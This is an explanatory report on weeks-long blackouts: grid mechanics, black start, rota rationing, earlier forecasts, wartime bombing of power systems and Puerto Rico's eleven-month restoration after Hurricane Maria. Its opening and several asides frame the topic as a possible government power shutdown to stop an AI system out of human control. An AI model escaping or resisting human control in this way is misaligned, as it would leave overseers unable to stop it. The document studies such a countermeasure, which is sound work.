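# Weeks without grid power: Puerto Rico, Venezuela and wartime Ukraine, and how long a deliberate shutdown could last

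## How a power grid works and how a long outage is measured

A power grid is the network of power plants, lines and transformers that supplies electricity to nearly every building in an industrial country. Most outages last minutes or hours. A few societies have lived through weeks or months of outages: Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria (2017–2018), Venezuela during its nationwide blackouts (2019) and Ukraine under Russian strikes (since October 2022). How long can a society go without grid power, and does it matter whether the outage is deliberate? The second question has become practical since 2025, because some proposals for stopping an AI system out of human control would have a government cut the power.

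### From the power plant to the home

Electricity reaches its users in three steps, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists as transmission, substation and distribution. Transmission lines carry power across a country at high voltage, because high voltage reduces the energy lost in the wires. At a substation, transformers change the voltage and switches route the power. Distribution lines then deliver it to buildings at lower voltage. The US grid has hundreds of thousands of miles of high-voltage line and millions of miles of low-voltage line, according to the US Energy Information Administration, in the EIA's *Electricity in the U.S.*

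Where the damage occurs therefore matters a good deal. One wrecked transmission substation can cut power to a city even if its street wiring is intact. A storm that brings down distribution lines leaves crews with thousands of small repairs, and each one restores only a few streets.

### Why supply must match demand at every second

The wires store almost no energy, so power plants have to generate electricity as fast as customers use it. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, treats a whole interconnected grid as one large machine in which every generator turns in step. How fast they turn sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if they draw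 less, it rises. NERC compares the frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

Small mismatches between supply and demand happen all the time and largely correct themselves. When the frequency drops, devices called governors make generators put out more power, and many electric motors draw less. When demand far exceeds supply, operators have to order emergency outages, which are immediate, unplanned cuts in demand to keep the grid from collapsing. Automatic equipment may make such cuts before anyone gives an order. If the cuts fall short, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, as NERC (2019) warned in a regulatory filing. Each plant that disconnects widens the gap for the others, and the failure spreads.

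A blackout can spread very fast. In November 1965, minor power fluctuations led automatic controls to shut off a line between New York State and Ontario, and within 20 minutes about 30 million people had no electricity, according to Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources*. Spain and Portugal lost power even faster on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, puts the first large loss of generation (355 megawatts, around Granada) at 12:32:57. Another 1,655 megawatts had been lost by 12:33:17. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the peninsula's grid was isolated and collapsing.

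Automatic cuts to demand began that day, but they could not stop the collapse because the problem was excessive voltage. Lines run at higher voltage when they are lightly loaded, so cutting off customers was the wrong response. An operator planning a deliberate shutdown, meaning a decision to cut power to an area and keep it off, would also have to account for how the grid reacts to lost demand. Cutting a large region's demand all at once would leave the plants outside it generating too much, and the blackout could spread well past the intended area. It would be safer to reduce demand and generation together, in steps.

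### Black start: restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans, fuel-handling machinery and control systems before they can generate any. The grid normally supplies it. When the grid is down, operators need a black start, in which they restart the system from a few plants that need no outside power. Gracia and colleagues describe the procedure in detail.

1. Operators find out what has failed and what still works. If remote monitoring is down, they send staff to key substations to read the gauges and work the switches by hand.
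2. The black-start plants start themselves. At a hydroelectric dam a small diesel generator can power the controls, water turns the turbine, and the plant then energizes its own transformer and the line leading out.
3. Operators open a "cranking path", a chain of lines and substations from the running plant to a larger one that cannot start alone. Power sent along the path starts the larger plant's pumps and fans.
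4. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping demand in step with what the running plants can supply.
5. The running plants and their customers now form an electrical island. In a large blackout, crews build several islands at once.
6. Operators bring two neighbouring islands to the same frequency, voltage and phase (the timing of the alternating current), and only then close the switch between them. They repeat this until one grid remains.

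CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, describes this building and joining of islands as the most common strategy among utilities.

The choice of plant in step 2 depends largely on how much power it needs to start. A hydroelectric plant needs 0.5 to 1% of its capacity and a gas turbine 1.5 to 2%, while a nuclear plant or one that raises steam by burning fuel needs 7 to 8%. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that means 5 to 10 megawatts if it is hydroelectric and 70 to 80 if it is nuclear or burns fuel to raise steam. Hydroelectric units are about 40% of the units that US operators keep ready for black start, though hydropower is only about a tenth of US capacity. Gas turbines also start quickly, but they depend on pipeline pressure, and the compressors that maintain it often run on electricity. Nuclear plants usually take several days to restart, so they can't help at the beginning.

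A restart can fail at step 4. When power returns after a long outage, every refrigerator, heater and pump in a district switches on at once, whereas normally they run at different times. Motors also draw a surge of current as they start. Gracia and colleagues put the combined effect, known as cold load pickup, at up to ten times normal demand for two to four seconds and up to twice normal for about half an hour. A newly restarted island with one or two generators may not be able to meet this demand, in which case it goes dark and the crews have to start again.

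Even so, a grid with sound equipment comes back in hours or days. After the 2025 blackout, some first attempts at black start failed, but Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, Power Peak Digest reported. Portugal restored its transmission system at 00:22 and Spain at 04:00, less than sixteen hours after the collapse. Spain could also draw power from the rest of Europe once it had reconnected, which would be impossible for a country whose neighbours had also lost power. Britain plans for a slower recovery. Under NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, the country's system operator must have arrangements in place by 31 December 2026 to restore 60% of each region's demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

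So a grid that stays dark for weeks is usually broken or short of fuel, or else someone is keeping it off.

### Why broken transformers take so long to replace

Crews can put up poles and string new wire within days if they have the materials. Large transformers are much harder to get. Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the biggest maker of them, put waiting times at up to 40 months in an interview for S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Power Magazine, a trade publication, gives lead times above two years for large units. The waits are long because factories have a backlog of orders. Since 2019, US demand has grown by 274% for transformers that connect power plants to the grid and by 116% for substation power transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers in 2025 fell 30% short of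 demand.

A utility that loses a large transformer usually looks for a spare or moves a working unit from a less important site, rather than wait three years for a new one. Gracia and colleagues count such moves as a normal part of restoration. Spare and movable units run out if many transformers fail together.

The clearest physical difference between a deliberate shutdown and other outages is that a shutdown destroys no equipment, so no transformers need replacing when it ends. If the whole grid had gone down, restarting it would still require a black start, which depends on fuel for the small generators and on voice and data links between control rooms and plants. A government that planned to restart the grid after several weeks would have to maintain the fuel supply and the links throughout the shutdown.

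### Total loss of supply and scheduled outages

"Weeks without power" can mean either a total loss of supply or weeks of scheduled outages. In a total loss of supply, no grid electricity reaches an area at any hour. Scheduled outages are planned cuts that rotate among areas, so that each area gets some hours of power a day. They ration electricity when the grid still works but can't supply enough electricity to meet demand.

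The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out how Britain would ration electricity by rota. Each network operator divides its customers into 18 blocks of roughly equal demand and cuts them off in three-hour periods. The national operator normally proposes the next day's rota by 14:00 and sends out switching times by 17:30, with the rota day starting at 00:30. If nine of the 18 blocks are off at any moment, the average customer loses power for 12 hours a day. To reach 18 hours a day, operators would have to keep 13 or 14 blocks off at all times.

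The rota leaves out critical loads, the users that operators supply first. In Britain these include major hospitals, waterworks, sewage plants, fuel terminals and some telecommunications sites. The British list also includes data centres vital to essential services, which complicates any attempt to stop computers by cutting power. Whether a site can be protected also depends on the wiring. If a hospital shares a line with the houses around it, an operator can keep the hospital on only by keeping the houses on too.

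Compare a town of 100,000 customers under each kind of outage.

| | Total loss for 10 days | Scheduled outages for 40 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours off per day | 24 | 18 |
| Hours off in all, per customer | 240 | 720 |
| Hours with power in all, per customer | 0 | 240 |
| Customer-hours lost in the town | 24 million | 72 million |

The forty days of scheduled outages add up to three times as many hours without power as the ten days of total loss, but the total loss is probably more dangerous to life. With six hours of power a day, a household can charge phones, cook and store water while the pumps run, and a clinic can turn off and refuel its generator. Under total loss, everything depends on backup power, meaning batteries and fuel-burning generators, and the town may have no working pumps to supply more fuel.

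Water supply, sewage pumping, telephones, hospital equipment, fuel pumps, card payments, refrigeration, lifts and most heating need electricity, including district heating, in which central plants pipe hot water to many buildings. Water and telephone service can fail within hours, which then disrupts other services such as health care, according to *The consequences of power outages, and factors contributing to social resilience* (2025), a study by the humanitarian research group REACH.

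### Customer-hours and deaths

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a long outage. REACH found definitions ranging from several hours to weeks. Measuring customer-hours lost avoids this problem. The measure is the number of metered customers without power multiplied by the hours they were without it, summed over all affected areas. It can be used to compare a short nationwide outage with a long one in a few districts.

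Each meter counts as one customer, so a holiday cottage counts as much as the pumping station that supplies a town's water. The total also gives the same weight to an hour in January as to an hour in May, and to the first hour as to the two-hundredth, by which time the food has spoiled and the generator may have broken down. A home with solar panels and a battery counts the same as one with neither.

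Deaths are closer to what people fear from a long outage, and there are two ways to count them. Officials can add up the deaths that a doctor or coroner has certified as caused by the outage, or statisticians can estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected for that period without the event. If a region would expect 1,000 deaths in a month and records 1,150, the excess is 150.

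The expected number of deaths makes that figure uncertain. Monthly deaths around 1,000 vary by about 32 either way through chance alone (the square root of the count), so an excess below about 60 may not reflect any real increase. The expected number also depends on which earlier years the statisticians average and how they account for people who have left. Suppose a tenth of the region's people, of ordinary age and health, moved away before the month began. The expected deaths would fall to 900 and the excess would rise to 250, though the number of actual deaths was the same. The excess also doesn't separate deaths caused by the outage from deaths caused by whatever came with it. After a hurricane it includes people who drowned, and in a war it may include people killed by shelling.

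Certified deaths have the opposite fault, because they can leave out deaths that an outage caused indirectly. If a generator's exhaust poisons a family, the certificate will probably record the link to the outage. But if a man with chronic lung disease dies on the ninth day without his oxygen machine, the doctor may write only "chronic lung disease". The outage may also go unrecorded when someone dies after missing a dialysis session, or has a fatal heart attack at home with no working telephone to call an ambulance. Doctors often do not know the circumstances, and the rules on what to record differ from place to place.

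The certified and excess death counts for one event can therefore differ many times over even if neither contains an arithmetic error. The certified count is usually a minimum. The excess count includes indirect deaths, but it also reflects chance and every other cause at work in the same weeks. In a deliberate shutdown of an undamaged country, excess deaths would measure the harm of the outage much more cleanly, because there would be no storm or bombardment whose effects had to be separated out.

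## What was expected of a long blackout before 2017

Before 2017, most beliefs about a long blackout came from written scenarios, because few industrial societies had been through one. These forecasts ranged from a few expensive weeks to the death of most Americans within a year. Air forces also had a theory that cutting off a country's electricity would make its people or leaders give in, and they had tried it in several wars.

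### The German study: supplies fail within days

The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment produced an unusually detailed forecast, published as a book in 2011. Its summary, *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), assumes an outage of at least two weeks across several German states. For each essential service, it examines what needs electricity, how long backup power would last and what the authorities could do once it ran out.

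| Service | Expected course |
| --- | --- |
| Telephones and internet | Home telephones fail at once, mobile networks overload within minutes, and the rest goes within days |
| Road traffic | Jams and accidents at first, then far fewer cars after 24 hours because most filling stations are shut |
| Water | Many reservoirs and backup generators can cover only a few hours |
| Food | Very few warehouses have backup power for more than two days, and shops empty within a few days |
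| Health care | Serious trouble after 24 hours, broad breakdown within a week |
| Payments | Transfers between banks continue, but cash machines stop and many branches close after several days |

Health care fails quickly in this forecast because the other failures all affect the hospitals. Dialysis centres and nursing homes close, and their patients go to the hospitals, which still have generators. The hospitals then run short of insulin, blood and dialysis fluid, while ambulances run short of fuel and most people can't call one. Petermann and colleagues expected many people to be dead or seriously harmed by the end of the first week unless help came from outside.

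Much of this depends on fuel. Germany held large oil reserves by law, mostly in above-ground tanks that could fill tanker trucks by gravity, without electricity. But Petermann and colleagues doubted that officials could get the fuel to the right places with the telephones down. Even the emergency services' new digital radio network had batteries for only two hours, compared with four to eight hours for the old one. Hospitals and waterworks with generators could run well beyond the times in the table if tankers kept reaching them. A government planning a deliberate shutdown could fill the tanks and assign the tankers beforehand.

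The study is less consistent on public order. It says the collapse of society as a whole would be nearly impossible to prevent, but its chapter on behaviour predicts helpfulness as well as violence and calls the usual assumptions about panic and apathy largely questionable. Researchers had hardly studied how people behave in a long emergency, so the study's timetable for batteries and fuel has a much firmer basis than its forecasts about crowds.

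### Where the 90% figure came from

People who cite the EMP Commission often make a far more alarming forecast, that 90% of Americans would die within a year of an attack by electromagnetic pulse (EMP). The US Congress created the commission to study such attacks. A nuclear warhead exploding high above a country sends out a pulse that can damage electronics over a very wide area.

The 90% death toll entered the record at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, whose transcript was published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population is dead a year after an EMP attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered, "We think that is in the correct range."

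In a few sentences, Graham argued that no country of 300 million had ever lost its infrastructure, so the best guide was the time when Americans mostly provided their own food. Graham said that probably about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy.

This is a very weak basis for a forecast. Thirty million is roughly the US population of 1860, but the land may have been able to feed more people than that. In 1930, when only about one farm in ten had electricity, the country had about 123 million people. That isn't a safe minimum either, because farms then had horses and hand tools that modern farms lack. Graham's answer included no estimates of food stocks, disease, repairs or foreign aid, all of which a serious calculation would need.

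Later witnesses gave the number more authority than this exchange could support. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that the commission's 2008 report gave two estimates, two-thirds dead or 90% dead, according to Power Magazine. Peter Vincent Pry, a campaigner on EMP, repeated the 90% figure to a House subcommittee, as Security Magazine reported in *Experts warn of EMP disaster*. But Lowell Wood, who sat on the commission, described its estimate as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for over a year. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes both that remark and Graham's answer. Ninety per cent of 300 million is 270 million, so people close to the commission were not repeating the same estimate.

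Bartlett also assumed that the pulse would wreck the large transformers and that replacing them would take about a year and a half. At the same hearing, Graham contrasted this with the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States, when protective equipment worked, nothing broke and power was back within two days. A deliberate shutdown, which destroys no equipment, would be closer to the 2003 blackout. Graham also agreed that an average city has about three days' food. That applies to a deliberate shutdown too, and it fits the German expectation of empty shops.

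### An insurer's scenario: two to four weeks

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies described a less extreme scenario in *Business Blackout* (2015). Hackers destroy 50 generators one July, or 100 in the worst version, and cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC. About half the area has power again within three days. Other places go without power for weeks or have scheduled outages.

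| Version | Weeks until 90% have power | Average days without power | Loss to the US economy over five years | Loss per average day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter | 2 | 3.8 | $243 billion | $64 billion |
| Longer | 3 | 8.1 | $544 billion | $67 billion |
| Extreme | 4 | 13.8 | $1,024 billion | $74 billion |

The last column divides the loss by the average days without power. Each extra day costs somewhat more than the one before, but the economy does not suddenly collapse at any point. This is partly because the modellers assumed that, for as long as the power was off, the affected areas would export nothing and that consumption and labour productivity would halve. The losses would be smaller if firms adapted after the first week, and could easily be larger if the water stayed off and people left the cities.

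The scenario also includes looting, deaths in overheated nursing homes, and failed hospital generators, with general unrest by the second week. Lloyd's says explicitly that the scenario is not a prediction. It was written to test insurers, so the unrest is evidence of little more than what informed people found plausible in 2015.

### Would people give in?

Air planners cared more about whether survivors would demand a change of policy than about how many people would die. Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force major, reviewed the record in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994) and thought they would not. He recounts that American aircraft destroyed 11 of North Korea's 13 generating plants in four days in June 1952, eliminating 90% of its power. The whole country was dark for two weeks, but the war continued for more than a year. By the end of May 1967, bombing had destroyed 85%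 of North Vietnam's generating capacity. The government kept its priority users supplied with some 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations, and went on fighting.

Griffith gave several reasons for these failures. Leaders who have committed themselves to a war may fear political defeat at home more than further damage. They also rarely go without electricity themselves. Griffith saw this as a prisoner in Baghdad in 1991, where most buildings had no electricity but a military intelligence bunker had light, heating and a working kitchen. Studies of the Second World War found that bombing lowered civilians' morale and made them apathetic, but seldom led them to actively oppose their governments. Griffith accepted such attacks only as a way to slow arms production in a long war against a country that could not import what it needed.

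The political scientist Robert Pape came to a similar view from a wider set of cases. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) argued that hurting civilians rarely makes a government concede, because wars usually concern things that people will suffer a great deal to keep, and because suffering tends to turn them against the attacker. After the Second World War, 62% of Germans from unbombed towns said they had trusted their leaders, against 48% from heavily bombed towns, a real difference but a small one given what the bombed towns had been through. Pape also argued that modern economies decline gradually under shortages, as people find substitutes, and have no "break points" at which they suddenly collapse. This contradicts the idea that a society without power falls apart after a fixed number of days.

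North Vietnam did sign a peace agreement soon after a second round of bombing in 1972 again removed almost 90% of its generating capacity. Griffith thought it was unclear how the power cuts affected that decision. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a later summary of the argument, Pape attributes the agreement to the bombing's effect on North Vietnam's army, which had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion that aircraft could help stop.

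*Does punishment work*, a 2022 article, raises a good objection to this whole body of evidence. It attributes the poor record of such bombing to a selection effect, since scholars have studied famous campaigns where punishment was likely to fail anyway. A government that gives in to a threat alone never appears among the bombed countries. The Korean and Vietnamese cases are also a poor guide to societies that need electricity for almost everything. Griffith quotes a journalist's observation that the Vietnamese had long been used to candles and oil lamps.

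Griffith and Pape both explain people's endurance partly by nationalism and hostility towards a foreign enemy. Neither had reason to consider a government that deliberately cut off its own citizens' power. Such a government would have no enemy aircraft to blame, and its support might run out much sooner than it did in Hanoi.

### Iraq in 1991 and Auckland in 1998

The closest test of these ideas on a country with a modern grid was the bombing of Iraq in 1991. Griffith reports that coalition bombing reduced the country's generating capacity from 9,500 megawatts to under 300. The planners hoped, among other things, that the hardship would encourage Iraqis to replace Saddam Hussein. Pape notes that all 43 of Iraq's top political and military leaders were still alive after 1 March. Revolts broke out that month, but they followed the army's defeat in Kuwait, and the regime crushed them.

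The loss of power severely harmed civilians. Water purification broke down, sewage got into the water supply and hospitals lost electricity. The resulting death toll is disputed. Griffith cites one estimate of 70,000 deaths from the lack of electricity, another of 100,000 deaths from disease after the war, and others as high as 170,000 casualties. Griffith considered these figures well above the number of deaths caused by the loss of power. They came from a survey of 9,034 households rather than from hospital records, and they ignored repairs that had restored electricity by the summer of 1991.

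Griffith's other argument is weaker. Griffith compares 70,000 deaths among 18 million Iraqis, or about 390 per 100,000, with deaths from dysentery and typhoid in Japan in 1944, and puts the Iraqi rate at almost 20 times the Japanese one. But Griffith's own figures for the two diseases add up to 35 per 100,000, which makes the ratio about 11. Also, nobody had bombed Japan's power system, so the Iraqi rate should be much higher if losing power kills people.

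The death toll remains uncertain because war damage and sanctions also affected Iraqis in the same months. A toll of 70,000 is about 0.4% of Iraq's population, and the 170,000 casualties would be 0.9% if all of them were deaths. Either toll is terrible, but even the higher one is about a hundredth of what the 90% forecast would imply.

Auckland was a much milder case. Between 22 January and 20 February 1998, all four main cables supplying the centre of New Zealand's largest city failed. The district went without normal supply for about five weeks, until engineers had put up an emergency overhead line. Firms brought in generators or moved their staff elsewhere, many residents left, and public order held. But the rest of the city still had electricity, so people could find a working tap, shop or office a short drive away. Auckland shows that a business district can close for five weeks without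 disaster, but it isn't evidence of what happens when the surrounding area has no power either.

### Predictions that a real blackout could test

The first prediction is that order collapses within about a week. In the German version, shops are empty after a few days of total power loss and medical care has broken down by day seven. In the Lloyd's version, there is general unrest in the second week. If hospitals and waterworks were still running on delivered fuel after a week, that would be evidence against the German timetable, even if their service was poor.

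The prediction of mass deaths is harder to test, because the 90% claim is about a whole country over a whole year. If the deaths were spread evenly, 7.5% of the population would die each month, or 225,000 people in a region of three million. The first month's toll might be much lower, because hunger kills slowly. But even a tenth of that rate would mean about 22,500 extra deaths in a month, in a region that normally has two or three thousand in total. An excess that large would be clear even if researchers disagreed about the expected number of deaths.

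The last prediction is that a long blackout will make a government under pressure change its policy or fall. Griffith and Pape expected such a government to hold out. Later blackouts would test the prediction in Ukraine, which was under foreign attack, and in Venezuela, where many people already blamed their own government.

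## Puerto Rico, 2017–2018: why restoring the grid took eleven months

On 20 September 2017 Hurricane Maria cut off every electricity customer in Puerto Rico, a US territory of 3.3 million people. The power company reconnected the last of them on 15 August 2018, ending the longest blackout in US history. The storm accounts for only part of those eleven months. Much of the rest was due to the grid's condition before the storm and to decisions officials made in the first six weeks.

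### The grid before the storm

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public monopoly, served about 1.5 million customers and owed about $9 billion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) that PREPA's costs exceeded its revenues and that demand had fallen by 18% in ten years as the economy shrank and people left. In July 2017, two months before Hurricane Maria, a federal oversight board put PREPA into a process much like bankruptcy.

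PREPA had saved money by neglecting maintenance. It cancelled its programme for cutting back trees near power lines, and officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later blamed that decision for some of the destruction. *How Puerto Rico became the worst grid disaster* (Ferris, 2018) reports that PREPA had also lost 1,000 operational staff in five years and that its power plants were 40 years old on average.

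The grid's layout made it easier to break. The largest plants are in the south and most customers are in the north, with mountains between them. Transmission lines cross the mountains on towers, many of them on summits, where the wind is strongest. A working plant on the south coast could not supply the north until crews had repaired a line over the mountains.

### What the two hurricanes destroyed

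Hurricane Irma passed close to the island on 6 and 7 September and cut power to 66% of customers. PREPA was still reconnecting hundreds of thousands of them two weeks later, when Maria came ashore with winds of 155 miles per hour and crossed almost the whole island from south-east to north-west.

Ferris reports that Maria damaged about 80% of the transmission towers, whereas a very strong hurricane on the mainland might damage 20%. These figures are probably rough, but engineers who had worked on many storms agreed that they had never seen such damage. Two-thirds of the substations were flooded or badly damaged. The sea flooded power plants on the coast, and the wind battered their cooling towers and turbines.

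FEMA had planned for a disaster that cut power to 73% of the island, according to Route Fifty's *FEMA Acknowledges Shortcomings In Puerto Rico Hurricane Response* (2018). The whole island lost power. If a quarter of it had kept its supply, crews could have rebuilt outwards from a working part of the grid, and they might have had a working port. Instead, neither the ports nor the airports had power, and San Juan's port reopened only after three days, in daylight hours. FEMA had also sent many of its local supplies to the neighbouring US Virgin Islands after Irma.

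### How quickly the power came back

The table combines two measures. The October figure, from Rhodium Group's *The World’s Second Largest Blackout* (2018), is the share of normal generation that was running again. The later figures, from GAO, are PREPA's estimates of the share of customers reconnected. PREPA could not estimate that share for the first 15 weeks.

| Date | Days after Maria | Share restored | Measure |
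| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late October 2017 | about 35 | 26% | Generation |
| 3 January 2018 | 105 | 58% | Customers |
| 10 February 2018 | 143 | 75% | Customers |
| 7 March 2018 | 168 | 90% | Customers |
| 20 March 2018 | 181 | 93% | Customers |
| 18 May 2018 | 240 | 99% | Customers |
| 15 August 2018 | 329 | 100% | Customers |

Nobody counted how many customers had power at two or three months. A straight line between the October and January figures would put the restored share at about 38% after two months and 52% after three, but these are rough guesses because the two figures measure different things.

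The generation figure probably overstates the early recovery for households. One factory can use as much electricity as hundreds of homes, so reconnecting a few large users raises generation quickly. GAO notes that total electricity sales were back at their old level by April and May 2018, while sales to households still lagged.

The customer figures leave out buildings too damaged to receive power safely, so "100%" does not mean everyone who had electricity before the storm. They also count every customer PREPA had reconnected, even if the power was out that day. On 18 April 2018 a transmission line between two southern plants failed and blacked out the whole island, yet the figure for that date is 97%. A week earlier, contractors had felled a tree onto a line and cut off 840,000 customers. Several major lines were still out of service, so the working ones had no backup.

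### Six weeks without a call for help

When a storm wrecks a grid on the US mainland, the local utility asks other utilities for crews under standing mutual aid agreements and repays their costs later. PREPA made no formal request until 31 October, six weeks after the storm and after the federal government had promised to cover all the costs. Its chief executive, Ricardo Ramos, told reporters in October that the company could not afford to repay other utilities.

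Help took even longer to arrive than PREPA had taken to request it. PREPA had no command structure for emergencies, so Carlos Torres, a recently retired manager from New York's electricity company, had to build one after he arrived on 3 November. Managers for the regional teams began to arrive in mid-December, and mutual-aid crews in mid-January. A smaller group from New York had come earlier under a separate agreement between the governors of New York and Puerto Rico.

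Ramos had hired Whitefish Energy, a two-man company from Montana, instead of using mutual aid. Its contract to repair the transmission system was worth $300 million. Whitefish had taken on more than 300 workers by the time PBS's *FEMA disavows Puerto Rico power contract amid investigations* described the political dispute over the deal. The Energy Mix's *New Details Emerge as Puerto Rico Cancels $300-Million Whitefish Energy Contract* (2017) reported that PREPA cancelled the contract at the end of October. Ramos resigned on 17 November.

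*FEMA’s Public Assistance Grant to PREPA* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, found that this contract and another with a firm called Cobra did not fully comply with federal rules. PREPA had been entitled to hire Whitefish without competing bids, but the prices may have been unreasonable. Whitefish got most of the public attention, though its crews did repair lines. PREPA probably lost more by not requesting thousands of mutual-aid workers in September.

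The number of line workers grew slowly. GAO's weekly counts total about 1,800 on 3 November, 3,300 in mid-December and nearly 6,000 at the peak on 2 February. By then, four and a half months after the storm, there was one worker for every 250 of the island's customers. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the mainland had 67,000 people at work within two weeks for 8.6 million customers, or one for every 130.

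The island could probably have used several thousand more people in November. Torres defended the small force, arguing that steep, narrow roads had no room for more crews and that ten mechanics can't fix a car ten times faster than one. GAO's figures give this little support, because each worker achieved roughly as much when the force was larger. About 4,000 line workers on average reconnected 12% of customers in the four weeks from 5 January, and about 5,600 reconnected 17% in the four weeks from 2 February. Better supplies of parts may explain some of the larger force's output.

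### An army that had never repaired a grid

On 30 September FEMA put the US Army Corps of Engineers in charge of federal repairs to the grid, because PREPA was overwhelmed. The Corps builds dams and flood defences, and its usual job after a hurricane is to install emergency generators. It had installed a record number in Puerto Rico by the end of May 2018, more than 2,300, compared with 310 after Hurricane Katrina. But it had never led grid repairs after a domestic disaster, and it had no contract ready for such work.

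The Corps awarded two repair contracts in mid-October and a third on 1 December. A rival bidder's legal protest delayed one of the contracts. Federal purchasing rules also made the Corps slower than a utility at buying parts. The Corps had about 490 line workers on the island, including contractors, in early November. In early February it had about 3,100, half the total workforce. By the end of June it had committed $1.5 billion to the three contracts.

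Relations with PREPA were poor at first. Puerto Rico's governor accused the Corps of lacking urgency, and the Corps found a PREPA warehouse full of supplies that the company had been hoarding. Differences in vocabulary also caused delays. PREPA called its distribution lines "circuits", while mainland crews called them "feeders", so for a long time visiting managers mistakenly thought the company had no maps of its lines.

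FEMA administrator Brock Long blamed deferred maintenance and a grid its owners had let decay, according to ENR's *Puerto Rico Grid Restoration Plagued by Historic Problems, New Challenges*. He was right, but the federal government knew about PREPA's finances before the storm and could have had a repair contract ready.

### Poles, barges and mountains

PREPA did not have enough equipment even for Irma, though Ramos had assured the public days before that storm that the utility had enough for 45 days. The mainland had little to spare because utilities in Texas, Florida and California had already claimed poles, wire and transformers after their own hurricanes and fires. Some of PREPA's equipment was also non-standard, so manufacturers had to make it to order.

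The Corps eventually delivered 51,000 poles, 5,400 miles of wire and 9,100 transformers. Most of the transformers were presumably small, pole-mounted units. Some of the poles came from trees that were still standing in South Carolina in December. Until well into February, mayors complained that repair crews were idle for lack of parts. One crew from Detroit splinted a snapped pole with a piece of wood.

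Everything had to cross about 1,000 miles of sea. On the mainland, a crew can drive overnight and start work the next day. For Puerto Rico, workers spent a day lining up as many as 100 trucks on a barge and another day chaining and welding them to the deck. The voyage then took one to two weeks. About a thousand trucks travelled this way.

The terrain also slowed repairs. Landslides had buried roads, and floods had carried away bridges. In places such as Comerío, where thickly forested hills rise a thousand feet, crews had to haul poles up slopes that trucks couldn't climb.

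### GAO's findings and the cost

GAO identified four kinds of causes for the delay: the difficulty of transport to an island, shortages of materials, the utility's poor finances and the poor condition of its grid, and federal agencies' inexperience in a role they had not planned for. It did not estimate how many weeks each one added.

The US Virgin Islands offer a rough comparison. The two hurricanes damaged more than 90% of the overhead lines there. Like Puerto Rico's utility, the local one was insolvent and had to bring in supplies by sea. Yet it had restored power to 90% of customers by 25 December, ten weeks before Puerto Rico reached that share. It had an easier task, with only 55,000 customers and far fewer miles of line, but it also had help much sooner, because federal line crews began to mobilise on 13 September, a week after Irma and before Maria struck. Poverty and distance alone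 therefore can't account for Puerto Rico's delay, and the size of the damage and the late start must explain a good part of it.

By 20 July 2018 FEMA had committed about $3.2 billion to restoring Puerto Rico's electricity, made up of $1.2 billion in grants and $2 billion for work by other federal agencies. GAO later put total federal spending on the restoration at about $3.9 billion, or $2,600 per customer. Much of that paid for temporary or partial repairs. Cost estimates for a grid that could withstand the next hurricane were several times higher, at $17.6 billion in one report and $26 billion in another.

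A deliberate shutdown would avoid most of these problems, but the organisational failures could recur. A grid operator with too few staff and no emergency command structure would also struggle to restart an undamaged grid.

### 3.4 billion customer-hours

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that Maria had cost Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands 3.4 billion customer-hours of electricity by early April 2018. For 2017, when the utilities could not count the customers who had power, it assumed that the share of customers with power equalled the share of generation restored. From January 2018 it used the utilities' counts. If large users got power back first, the method somewhat understates how long households went without power in 2017.

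The total comes to about 2,270 hours, or 94 days, for each of Puerto Rico's 1.5 million customers. This is slightly too high, because the total includes the Virgin Islands. Counting their 55,000 customers as well lowers the average to 91 days. Even if all of them had been without power until 8 March, when the last was reconnected, they would account for only about 0.23 billion customer-hours, and Puerto Rico's own average would still be 88 days.

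As a separate check, linear interpolation between the October estimate, the January count and the later daily counts in GAO's data gives an average of about 90 days without power per customer in Puerto Rico, or 3.2 billion customer-hours, which agrees well with Rhodium's total. The check also helps resolve an inconsistency in Rhodium's account. Rhodium reports that 55% of Puerto Rico was without power at the start of 2018, but PREPA counted 58% with power a few days later. Rhodium probably reversed the figure when writing its account. Even if it used the wrong figure in its calculation, the error would have raised the total by only about 5%.

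Ninety days is more than six times the average outage in the worst version of the Lloyd's scenario. Rhodium ranked the blackout as the world's second largest, after the one Typhoon Haiyan caused in the Philippines in 2013 (6.1 billion customer-hours). The ranking excludes blackouts caused by war, such as Iraq's in 1991.

The average outage lasted 90 days, but many customers had power back within two months, while more than a tenth waited over five. The period from early April to August added only about one day to the average because so few customers were still waiting, but for them it was the seventh to the eleventh month without power.

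### Why the last tenth took as long as the rest

PREPA took 168 days to reconnect 90% of its customers and another 161 days to reconnect the rest. Crews generally start with the repairs that restore power to the most people, so by spring most of the remaining work was on small lines that each served a few houses, often at the end of a mountain road.

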